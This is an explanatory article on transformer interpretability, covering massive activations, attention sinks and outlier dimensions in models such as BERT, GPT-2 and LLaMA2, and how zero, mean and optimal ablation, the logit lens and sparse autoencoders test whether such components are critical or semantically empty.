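# Transformer components that are critical but carry no readable concept: massive activations, attention sinks and outlier dimensions

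## What "functionally critical" and "semantically empty" mean, and how each is tested

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes by studying its parts, and they mostly look for parts that represent something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role. But many language models also contain a handful of enormous numbers, a token that receives most of the attention, or a few coordinates with unusually large values. Removing some of these severely damages the model's performance, yet none of them corresponds to an obvious concept.

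A component is functionally critical if the model depends on it, and semantically empty if it carries no readable concept. These two claims need different experiments, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of the other.

### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running vector is the token's residual stream, or hidden state, and each of its coordinates is a dimension. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the state after $i$ blocks as a plain sum:

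$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j))$$

Here $h_1$ is the starting vector and $F_j$ is the $j$-th block. A vector that an early block adds to the stream therefore stays there until a later block adds its negative.

Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, then compares the current token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. Because the weights must sum to one, the head has to distribute its full weight among the tokens in view even if none is relevant. The first token can attend only to itself, and every later token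 can attend to it.

Before each block, most recent models rescale the residual stream with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) For a vector $h$ with $d$ dimensions,

$$\bar h_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}\; g_i$$

where $g_i$ is a learned weight for dimension $i$. Multiplying the whole vector by ten changes nothing, since the factor cancels. But all dimensions share one denominator, so a single huge value shrinks everything else. Take the vector (1, −1, 1, 1000) and set the weights to 1. The denominator is about 500, and the result is roughly (0.002, −0.002, 0.002, 2). The next block receives a bounded vector in which three of the four original values have all but vanished.

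After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. One can therefore compute how much each head or feed-forward block contributes directly to each logit, if one treats the final normalization as a fixed scaling.

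### One value, one token, one dimension

A massive activation is a single value in the residual stream, at one token and one dimension. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines it as a value with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest value listed is 7,100 and the median is about 0.3. A token with massive activations is called a spike token. It is usually the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a period or a line break.

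An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads, whether or not it is relevant to the tokens that attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports a definition that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds $\tau$ times the average total, with $\tau$ as high as 1,000 in some work. The attention weights from each position sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and a token can exceed a threshold of 1,000 only in a text with more than 1,000 positions. The survey also requires that a sink contribute little meaning. With that requirement, the definition already assumes that sinks are semantically empty, so experiments that rely on it can't test whether they are.

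An outlier dimension, or rogue dimension, is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values, or whose normalization weights $g_i$, are unusually large across many tokens or layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues reuse a criterion from work on compressing models. They count a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude is above 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, two of Meta's open-weight models, and none of them holds massive activations. The two categories can overlap, however, when outliers are identified by weights instead of values. Dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B holds a massive activation, and earlier work had already found that it has an outlier weight in the normalization layer.

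Massive activations and sinks overlap more, because spike tokens also tend to attract the attention. But the two can be separated. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with altered normalization in which sinks persisted after the massive activations had nearly disappeared. *Mind the Spike* (2026) notes that in models that also take images, the relation between the two depends on how one identifies massive activations. A result about one phenomenon may therefore not hold for another, even when both occur on the same token.

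### Functionally critical: zero ablation and mean ablation

Researchers test whether a model depends on a part by ablating it, which means running the model with the part's value replaced and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Zero ablation replaces the value with zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the part's average value over some set of texts.

The equation $y = wx + b$ shows how a component can be indispensable yet carry no information about the input. With $w = 2$, $b = 100$ and inputs $x$ of 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are 102, 104 and 106. Zero ablation of $b$ changes every output by 100. Mean ablation of $b$ changes nothing, because $b$ is always 100 and therefore carries no information about $x$. Zero ablation of $wx$ changes the outputs by at most 6. Mean ablation replaces $wx$ with its mean, 4, so the output is always 104. This is an error of at most 2, but the output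 no longer depends on $x$. Ranking the terms by zero-ablation damage therefore places $b$ far above $wx$, even though only $wx$ carries information about the input.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behave like $b$. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's performance, but fixing them at their means left it intact.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a value can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the input that later computation needed. In spoofing, the replacement itself misleads later computation, for instance by producing a combination of values that never occurred in training. Replacing a value with zero often causes spoofing because there is no reason for zero to be neutral for a model, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for this reason.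 *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that all components share one residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can give relevant ones in later layers inputs outside their normal range.

Li and Janson estimate how much of the damage is spoofing by searching for the replacement constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. A constant cannot carry information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the least damaging constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage from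 zero ablation was spoofing.

Mean ablation has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A component that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has a mean of 0, a value it never takes. Any harm from mean ablation could therefore come from either the lost information or the substituted average itself, whereas if there is no harm, the model was not using the component's variation on those texts.

Mean ablation of a massive activation has to use the average at the same position across many texts, not the average over all tokens. If a dimension is 2,500 at the first token of a 4,096-token text and close to zero elsewhere, its mean over all tokens is about 0.6. Replacing the first token's value with that mean is nearly the same as zero ablation.

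A component is "functionally critical" if zero-ablating it severely damages a particular trained model, on particular texts, by a particular measure. A component can meet this definition even if not every transformer needs it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained models and found that suppressing either massive activations or sinks during training need not make a model worse at predicting text.

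### Semantically empty: three tests

Claims that a part is empty rest on at least three kinds of evidence, and papers do not always say which they have.

#### The value does not vary with the input

The most direct test is to feed in many texts and compare the spread of the value with its size. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of its magnitude. An activation of median size averaged −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6, about twice its magnitude. Relative spread is the better measure here, even though the massive activation varies far more in absolute terms, because RMSNorm divides the vector by a quantity dominated by the massive values before passing it to the next block.

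The position of a constant value can still carry information. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested nearly every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.93% of the items became spike tokens there, but the same items rarely did later in a text. The spike therefore doesn't identify the first word, though it does mark the position as first, and a spike on a period marks a delimiter. This test supports the claim that the spike has no semantic content, but not the stronger claim that it carries no information.

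#### No description predicts when the part is active

The usual measure is the automated interpretability score. In the *SAEBench* (2025) version, a language model receives texts on which the part is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a short description of the part. A second model receives the description and 14 unlabelled texts: two with the highest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten chosen at random. It picks the ones that should activate the part, and the score is its accuracy. If the part is inactive on all ten random texts, a judge that picks none of the 14 scores 10 out of 14, or 71%, regardless of the description.

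In an older version, the second model predicts the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Correlation is undefined for an activation that never changes, so *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws its random fragments only from those where the activation varies. Under this rule, a component with a perfectly constant activation gets no score, rather than a low one.

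A low score can also mean that the description is poor, or that the pattern is real but hard to put into words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids written descriptions by having a language model pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activate the part and one that does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A description can also score high without naming the kind of concept researchers were looking for. For example, "fires on the first token" predicts many massive activations almost perfectly.

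#### The logit lens shows no readable tokens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final state. It normalizes the vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, and shows which tokens score highest. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the direction that a single component writes. If the top tokens look like a random sample of the vocabulary, the component has no readable direct effect on the output.

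An unreadable result is weak evidence of emptiness, because the logit lens often fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions for several model families. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. One reason for the failures is that the lens replaces everything later layers would have added with zero. If those additions have a non-zero average, the network may rely on that average as a bias. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a linear map and a constant for each layer and applies them before the unembedding matrix. It recovers predictions where the logit lens shows none. Information can also lie in directions that the unembedding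 matrix does not read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of early layers that store a token's position.

#### Where the tests disagree

Such a position signal looks empty through the logit lens, yet it varies from token to token and is easy to describe. A massive activation at the first token keeps nearly the same value whatever the text, but a five-word description is still enough to locate it. A constant vector that raised the scores of common words such as "the" on every input would be readable through the lens but would carry no information about the text. Calling a component "semantically empty" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the test.

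### Why meaningful-looking parts get the attention

Interpretability work leans towards parts that look meaningful for largely practical reasons. A researcher who wants to know what a part does collects the texts on which it is most active and looks for a common thread; parts with a visible thread get studied, and the rest tend to drop out. Automated descriptions and scores extend this habit to far more parts than anyone could read through, although *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds the preference into the parts themselves. It is a second network that takes an activation vector $x$, computes a longer list of non-negative numbers $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ form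 a dictionary of directions, and each entry is a latent. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second, with its strength set by $\lambda$, charges for every active latent. Sparsity often does produce latents that match single concepts, according to *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknowns, which treats a concept as something a natural-language description can express. The charge falls hardest on a latent that is active all the time. A contribution that is the same at every token avoids it altogether by going into the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is not a latent and which the scoring pipeline never asks anyone to describe.

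## Outlier dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Some of the earliest evidence that a few coordinates can be indispensable comes from BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT is trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text, so each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. RoBERTa has the same design but was trained differently. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token, so each token cannot attend to later ones.

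BERT and RoBERTa also normalize in a different place from most recent models. Their LayerNorm does not rescale a copy of the residual stream for the next block to read. It rescales the stream itself, and its output becomes the new stream. For dimension $j$ of a vector $x$, it computes

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are a learned scale and bias. If both weights are zero, dimension $j$ comes out as exactly zero for every token.

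### Disabling 48 weights in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) used these two weights to find outlier dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if both $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. (For BERT-large they accepted a third of the layers, and for RoBERTa two standard deviations.) Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions qualified, numbers 308 and 381. They disabled a dimension by setting its scale and bias to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 24 weights. Disabling both dimensions changes 48 of the model's about 110 million weights.

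The table gives the loss on hidden words in Wikipedia text. The column for random dimensions averages the loss over 1,000 draws of the same number of non-outlier dimensions.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Loss, intact model | Loss, random dimensions disabled | Loss, outlier dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
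| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right word. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, disabling the outlier dimensions lowers the typical probability from about 10% to about 1% in BERT-base, and from about 14% to 0.04% in RoBERTa. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, RoBERTa with its outlier dimensions disabled filled the gap in "comedy, ..., and horror" with "dinner". With two random dimensions disabled instead, it correctly chose "action".

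The damage carries over to practical tasks. Kovaleva's team fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) on each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and then disabled the two dimensions. The score fell by 44.1 points on rating how similar two sentences are, by 32.3 on judging grammatical acceptability and by 27.9 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling random pairs of dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points. Each outlier also affects a different task most. Disabling only dimension 308 lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammaticality score by about 2, while disabling only dimension 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

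Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). Accuracy on the inference task, MNLI, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs. The effect therefore held across runs, although its size on some of the smaller tasks varied by 15 points or more.

When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two dimensions before fine-tuning rather than after, no task lost more than 2.9 points. The finished model depends on these dimensions, but four epochs of further training repaired nearly all the damage.

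Disabling the two outlier dimensions in BERT-base raised the loss to 4.53. Zeroing the 24 largest scales and their biases raised it only to 2.74, and selecting by the largest biases instead raised it to 3.42, so size alone does not explain why the outlier weights matter. Disabling the outliers in only the first or only the last layer did little. Disabling them over longer stretches of layers raised the loss more, which suggests that the model depends on these dimensions being consistently large across its layers.

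All of these experiments are zero ablations, so they don't show whether the effects come from removing a constant or removing information. The weights suggest that both may be involved. In layer 11, dimension 381 has a scale of 0.185, against an average of 0.817, and a bias of 1.234, against an average of −0.040. The normalization therefore shrinks differences between tokens in that dimension and adds a large constant. Dimension 308 has the largest scale in the layer, 1.671, so the normalization amplifies its differences between tokens. Mean-ablating the two dimensions would probably have very different effects.

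### The same ablation in larger models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered outlier dimensions while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers. A few huge values stretch the range the 8 bits must cover, and many small values then round to zero. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it had a magnitude of at least 6 across enough layers and tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues later applied this criterion to LLaMA2 and found that no such dimension held a massive activation.

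In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. No model up to 13 billion parameters had more than seven outlier dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 600–1,000% (to 7–11 times its original value), while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. Similarly, BERT-base's loss increase of 2.23 multiplies its perplexity by about 9.

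The ablation also made attention more diffuse, reducing the largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20% on average. Dettmers and colleagues measured this one layer at a time, passing the original attention weights forward, so the drop in a given layer does not come from errors accumulated in earlier layers.

Most of these outlier dimensions are one-sided, meaning their large values are always positive or always negative. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the middle half of the large values in the most common outlier dimension lay between −63 and −45, while ordinary dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. Such a dimension has a large constant part, so the perplexity figures show that these dimensions are critical, but not that they carry much information.

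The evidence on GPT-2 is less uniform. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the most damaging dimension in GPT-2 large, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six dimensions at once in the same model, however, multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Several dimensions may serve the same function, so that the others compensate when one is disabled. This is likelier than Kovaleva and colleagues' suggestion that the model's size made it more robust, since disabling six dimensions did so much damage and the larger models in *LLM.int8()* were not robust either.

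### Dimensions that dominate cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two token vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{j}\frac{u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so we can compute each dimension's share. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. One dimension supplied 88% of the average similarity in the second-to-last layer of BERT, and one supplied 99.6% in the same layer of XLNet, another language model of that period. The largest share in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, was 3%.

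A small example shows how this happens. Suppose two 768-dimensional vectors both have the value 50 in one dimension, and their other 767 entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared dimension adds 50 × 50 = 2,500 to the dot product. The other products are positive as often as negative, so their sum is typically no larger than about 28, the square root of 767. Each vector has a squared length of about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267. The cosine is then roughly

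$$\frac{2500}{3267}\approx 0.77$$

even though the vectors have nothing else in common. To standardize a dimension, one subtracts its mean over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation. If the large dimension is 50 give or take 1, standardizing turns it into an ordinary entry with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cosine drops to within about 0.04 of zero. (If the dimension is exactly 50 for every token, its standard deviation is zero and one simply drops it.)

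If the large dimension is instead +50 for half of all tokens and −50 for the other half, the cosine between two tokens is about 0.77 when their signs match and −0.77 when they don't. Subtracting the mean does nothing because the mean is already zero, but dividing by the standard deviation of 50 still solves the problem. A constant 50 raises every similarity by about the same amount, so the other 767 dimensions still determine which pairs are closest. With ±50, similarity depends almost entirely on whether the signs match. A direction with very large variance can also dominate squared error, and therefore the training of a sparse autoencoder.

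Real models contain dimensions of the second kind. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension, recomputed the cosines and checked how well the new values predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in BERT's second-to-last layer and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after the top dimension was removed and 23% after the top three were removed. The dominant dimensions responded especially to the full stop and to the first position in the text. Standardizing brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, so the information about word meaning was already present in dimensions too small to affect the original cosines.

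Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, reached a similar result by setting the outlier dimensions to zero in the vectors they compared. This removed the similarity between random tokens. It also improved the best accuracy when they used cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. These results are compatible with the damage in *BERT Busters* because Luo's team edited vectors that the network had already computed, while Kovaleva's team changed the network itself, and the change spread through every later layer.

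The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between share of the cosine and effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Across the models, these dimensions often had more influence than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

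This is compatible with the evidence that outlier dimensions are critical, because the large losses came from removing a dimension throughout the network. Timkey and van Schijndel changed a single dimension in a single late layer, and Kovaleva and colleagues also saw little damage when they disabled BERT's outliers only in the last layer. A dimension that is critical to the model as a whole can therefore be nearly irrelevant at the layer where a researcher measures similarity.

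### Position, frequency and attention

Two accounts of what the outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa represent appeared at about the same time. Luo and colleagues traced them to the positional embeddings, the vectors a model adds to its input to mark each token's position. In the release of BERT they used, dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of token vectors, though other releases have their outliers in different dimensions. The embedding for the first position already had an extreme value in dimension 557, but the embeddings for other positions did not. The first LayerNorm then gave every token a large value there. When they trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, the outlier dimension contributed more than any other.

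They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without positional embeddings. Only the normal version, with the embeddings, developed an outlier dimension. But the version without them barely worked. Its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal one, because a model that can attend in both directions can't determine word order without position information. Dettmers and colleagues found that the number of outlier dimensions rose steadily as perplexity fell. So the version without positional embeddings may have developed no outlier dimension because it lacked position information, or simply because it was a poor model.

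Puccetti and colleagues proposed that outlier dimensions are related to word frequency. They ran BERT on Wikipedia text and correlated the size of each outlier dimension with how common the token is in a corpus resembling BERT's training data. The correlations were much higher than for random dimensions, and leaving out BERT's special start and separator tokens did not change the overall trend. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also did the most harm. Dimension 308 tracked frequency in the early layers, but disabling it did the most harm to word prediction near the end of the network. Frequency therefore does not explain why the model needs dimension 308, though it may explain why it needs dimension 381.

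To test for a causal link, they trained three medium-sized BERT models on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence. The second model's text had one only after every 256 tokens, which cut the number of separators roughly tenfold. For the third, they kept the separators but replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, the inference task.

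| Training text | Intact model | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Far fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the frequency account, since flattening the word distribution left no outlier that mattered much. Puccetti's team note that the flattened text also made the model worse, which could explain part of the change. The middle row is hard to explain by the separator's own frequency, because the worst outlier became more damaging when there were a tenth as many separators. The team suggest that this model developed only one harmful outlier and depended on it more heavily.

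Their results on other kinds of data fit the idea that a large, uneven vocabulary matters. They found no outliers in a model of protein sequences or in one of audio, both of which have vocabularies of only a few dozen tokens. But a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image, did have outliers, and word frequency can't be the cause there because the model isn't trained on words. Disabling two dimensions in it lowered accuracy on a task with 100 image classes from 92.5% to 84.9%, but had almost no effect on a task with ten classes.

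The damage may come from disrupted attention. In BERT's heads, nearly every token often attends to the same separator or punctuation mark, the pattern that defines an attention sink. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the two outlier dimensions, this pattern disappeared in an example sentence. Over 1,500 text passages, tokens with larger values in those dimensions also tended to receive more attention. These results agree with the more diffuse attention reported in *LLM.int8()*. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that the lost attention is linked to the lost accuracy, but they did not test whether restoring the attention pattern alone would recover the accuracy.

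An outlier dimension that tracks position or token frequency is not empty in the strict sense, because it varies with the input and a short description predicts part of its behaviour.

### Classifying sentences from one dimension

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether a single dimension could classify sentences. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks from GLUE and kept only the dimension with the highest variance in each model's final sentence vector. Sentences with a value above a threshold in that dimension got one label, and the rest got the other. The threshold was the dimension's average over 500 training sentences plus an offset. They tried offsets from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with the labels both ways round, and kept the rule with the best training accuracy.

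In GPT-2 this worked almost as well as the full model. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for all 768 dimensions. The average relative drop over the five tasks was 2.85%. The same rule did much worse in BERT and RoBERTa, where the average drops were 16.33% and 19.23%. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.35% to 63.85%, and guessing would give about 50%.

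In BERT and RoBERTa, the information was still concentrated in a single dimension, but not the one with the highest variance. When Rudman and colleagues tested each dimension separately, the best one scored on average within 1.5% of the full BERT model and within 0.5% of the full RoBERTa model. The best dimension also tended to have unusually high variance. Picking the highest scorer of 768 dimensions favours lucky ones, which may be why a single dimension occasionally beat the full model on the smallest tasks.

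This rules out the view that outlier dimensions are always empty, but it is weaker evidence about the dimensions in *BERT Busters* than the title of Rudman's paper suggests. Rudman's team define an outlier as any dimension whose variance is at least five times the average. By this measure, BERT had 2 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 62 after. Fine-tuning adjusts the final vector until a simple classifier can separate the two labels, so finding the label there afterwards is not surprising and does not show what the dimension carried before. The evidence is stronger for GPT-2, where the same three dimensions had the highest variance before and after fine-tuning. Even there, the threshold rule shows only that the label is present in the dimension. Nobody tested whether changing the dimension's value would change the model's answer.

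### A constant push towards common words

The clearest account of what outlier dimensions do comes from a study of newer models, *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025). It examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model predicted the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia fragments, each 100 words long. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median value over the fragments was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Unlike massive activations, these dimensions have large values for most inputs.

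They then ran each model with the outlier dimensions set to zero, and again with all the other dimensions set to zero instead.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers removed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted: intact / removed / only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 / 11,116 / 195 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 / 7,098 / 712 |
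| Llama-3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 / 12,030 / 150 |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 / 13,320 / 655 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 / 11,233 / 710 |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 / 9,026 / 85 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 / 8,539 / 79 |
| StableLM-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 / 1,821 / 96 |

Removing equally many random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and keeping only random dimensions gave an accuracy below 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions alone produced mostly very common tokens. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. "The" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers in this data, so a model can score a few percent by predicting such words without using the text.

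Outlier dimensions can raise the score of "the" even where the model predicts a rarer word. A token's logit is a sum over dimensions, so Macocco and colleagues computed the contributions of the outliers and the other dimensions separately. In contexts where Pythia-12b predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly what they add where "the" is the prediction. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, this multiplies the odds of "the" about 150-fold against a token that gets no such boost. The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions gave it an even larger advantage over "the".

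The outlier dimensions work much like the $b$ in $y = wx + b$. They supply a fixed preference for common words, and the rest of the vector adjusts it to the context. In Pythia-12b, 20 of the 39 unusually large biases in the final LayerNorm fall on outlier dimensions, which supports this comparison. The outlier dimensions are not perfectly constant, because the activation of several also rises or falls with how common the predicted word is. Macocco's team set the dimensions to zero, which removes both the constant part and this variation, so the accuracy figures do not show how much each contributes to the damage. Mean ablation would separate the two by keeping the constant part and removing only the variation.

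The mechanism develops during training. After 500 steps, Pythia-12b had only one outlier dimension but already predicted common words too often. Dozens of outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. At step 16,000, removing them lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%.

This finding seems to conflict with the results for BERT. Puccetti and colleagues observed over 200,000 sentences that disabling BERT's outliers made it predict common words more often, whereas removing them from the newer models made common words rarer. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The place of the ablation probably matters too. In BERT, the change passes through all 12 layers and damages the model's representation of the context, and a model with little usable context does best by predicting common words. In the newer models, the change affects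 only the final vector, where the preference for common words directly affects the scores.

### Does word frequency count as a concept?

The interpretability of an outlier dimension depends on whether it tracks the frequency of the token at its position or raises the scores of frequent tokens in the output. BERT's dimension 381 tracks frequency, at least in the middle layers. The description "larger on common tokens" is easy to understand and predicts some of the activation, which is all that an automated interpretability score requires. If a concept is anything a natural-language description can express, frequency is one, but it is not a concept about meaning. A comma and "the" are both common, and neither indicates what a text is about. Such a dimension is interpretable, although one can call it semantically empty in this narrow sense.

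To the extent that the dimensions that push towards common words are constant, they carry no information about the input text. They encode which words are common in the language as a whole. "Raises the score of common words" describes only their effect on the output, which a researcher can find by multiplying such a dimension by the unembedding matrix. Collecting the texts where the dimension is most active will not reveal its role, because it is active nearly everywhere and those texts have no distinguishing feature in common.

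Three of Macocco's eight models do not fit this explanation. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the logits and removing them has little effect, so they have no known role but are not critical. In StableLM-12b, removing the 23 outlier dimensions lowers accuracy by 19 points, but on their own they do not favour any particular token, and removing them makes the model's predictions less varied rather than more. These 23 dimensions come closest to being both critical and unreadable, although so far "unreadable" means only that nobody has found what they do.

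## Four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B

Zero ablation alone could not show whether outlier dimensions matter as constants or because they carry information. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran both zero and mean ablation on massive activations, with the most striking results for four values in LLaMA2-7B.

### Where the four values sit

LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Massive activations appear in only two of those dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token of the text and the first period or line break. A text therefore has four massive activations if it contains a period or line break, and two otherwise.

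In one example, the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median was about 0.2. Only the first four exceed the threshold of roughly 1,000 times the median, or 200. Only 1% of all values exceeded 1.1. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the hidden state at each layer contains almost 17 million values, but only these few are massive.

The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle layers typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same dimensions. Late layers then cancel the massive activations by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

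Other models show a similar pattern, but the dimensions and tokens differ. LLaMA2-13B has two massive activations, in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and both are always on the first token, whatever it is. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, massive activations also occur on other delimiters and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Training LLaMA2-7B as a chat assistant left the positions and sizes of its massive activations largely unchanged.

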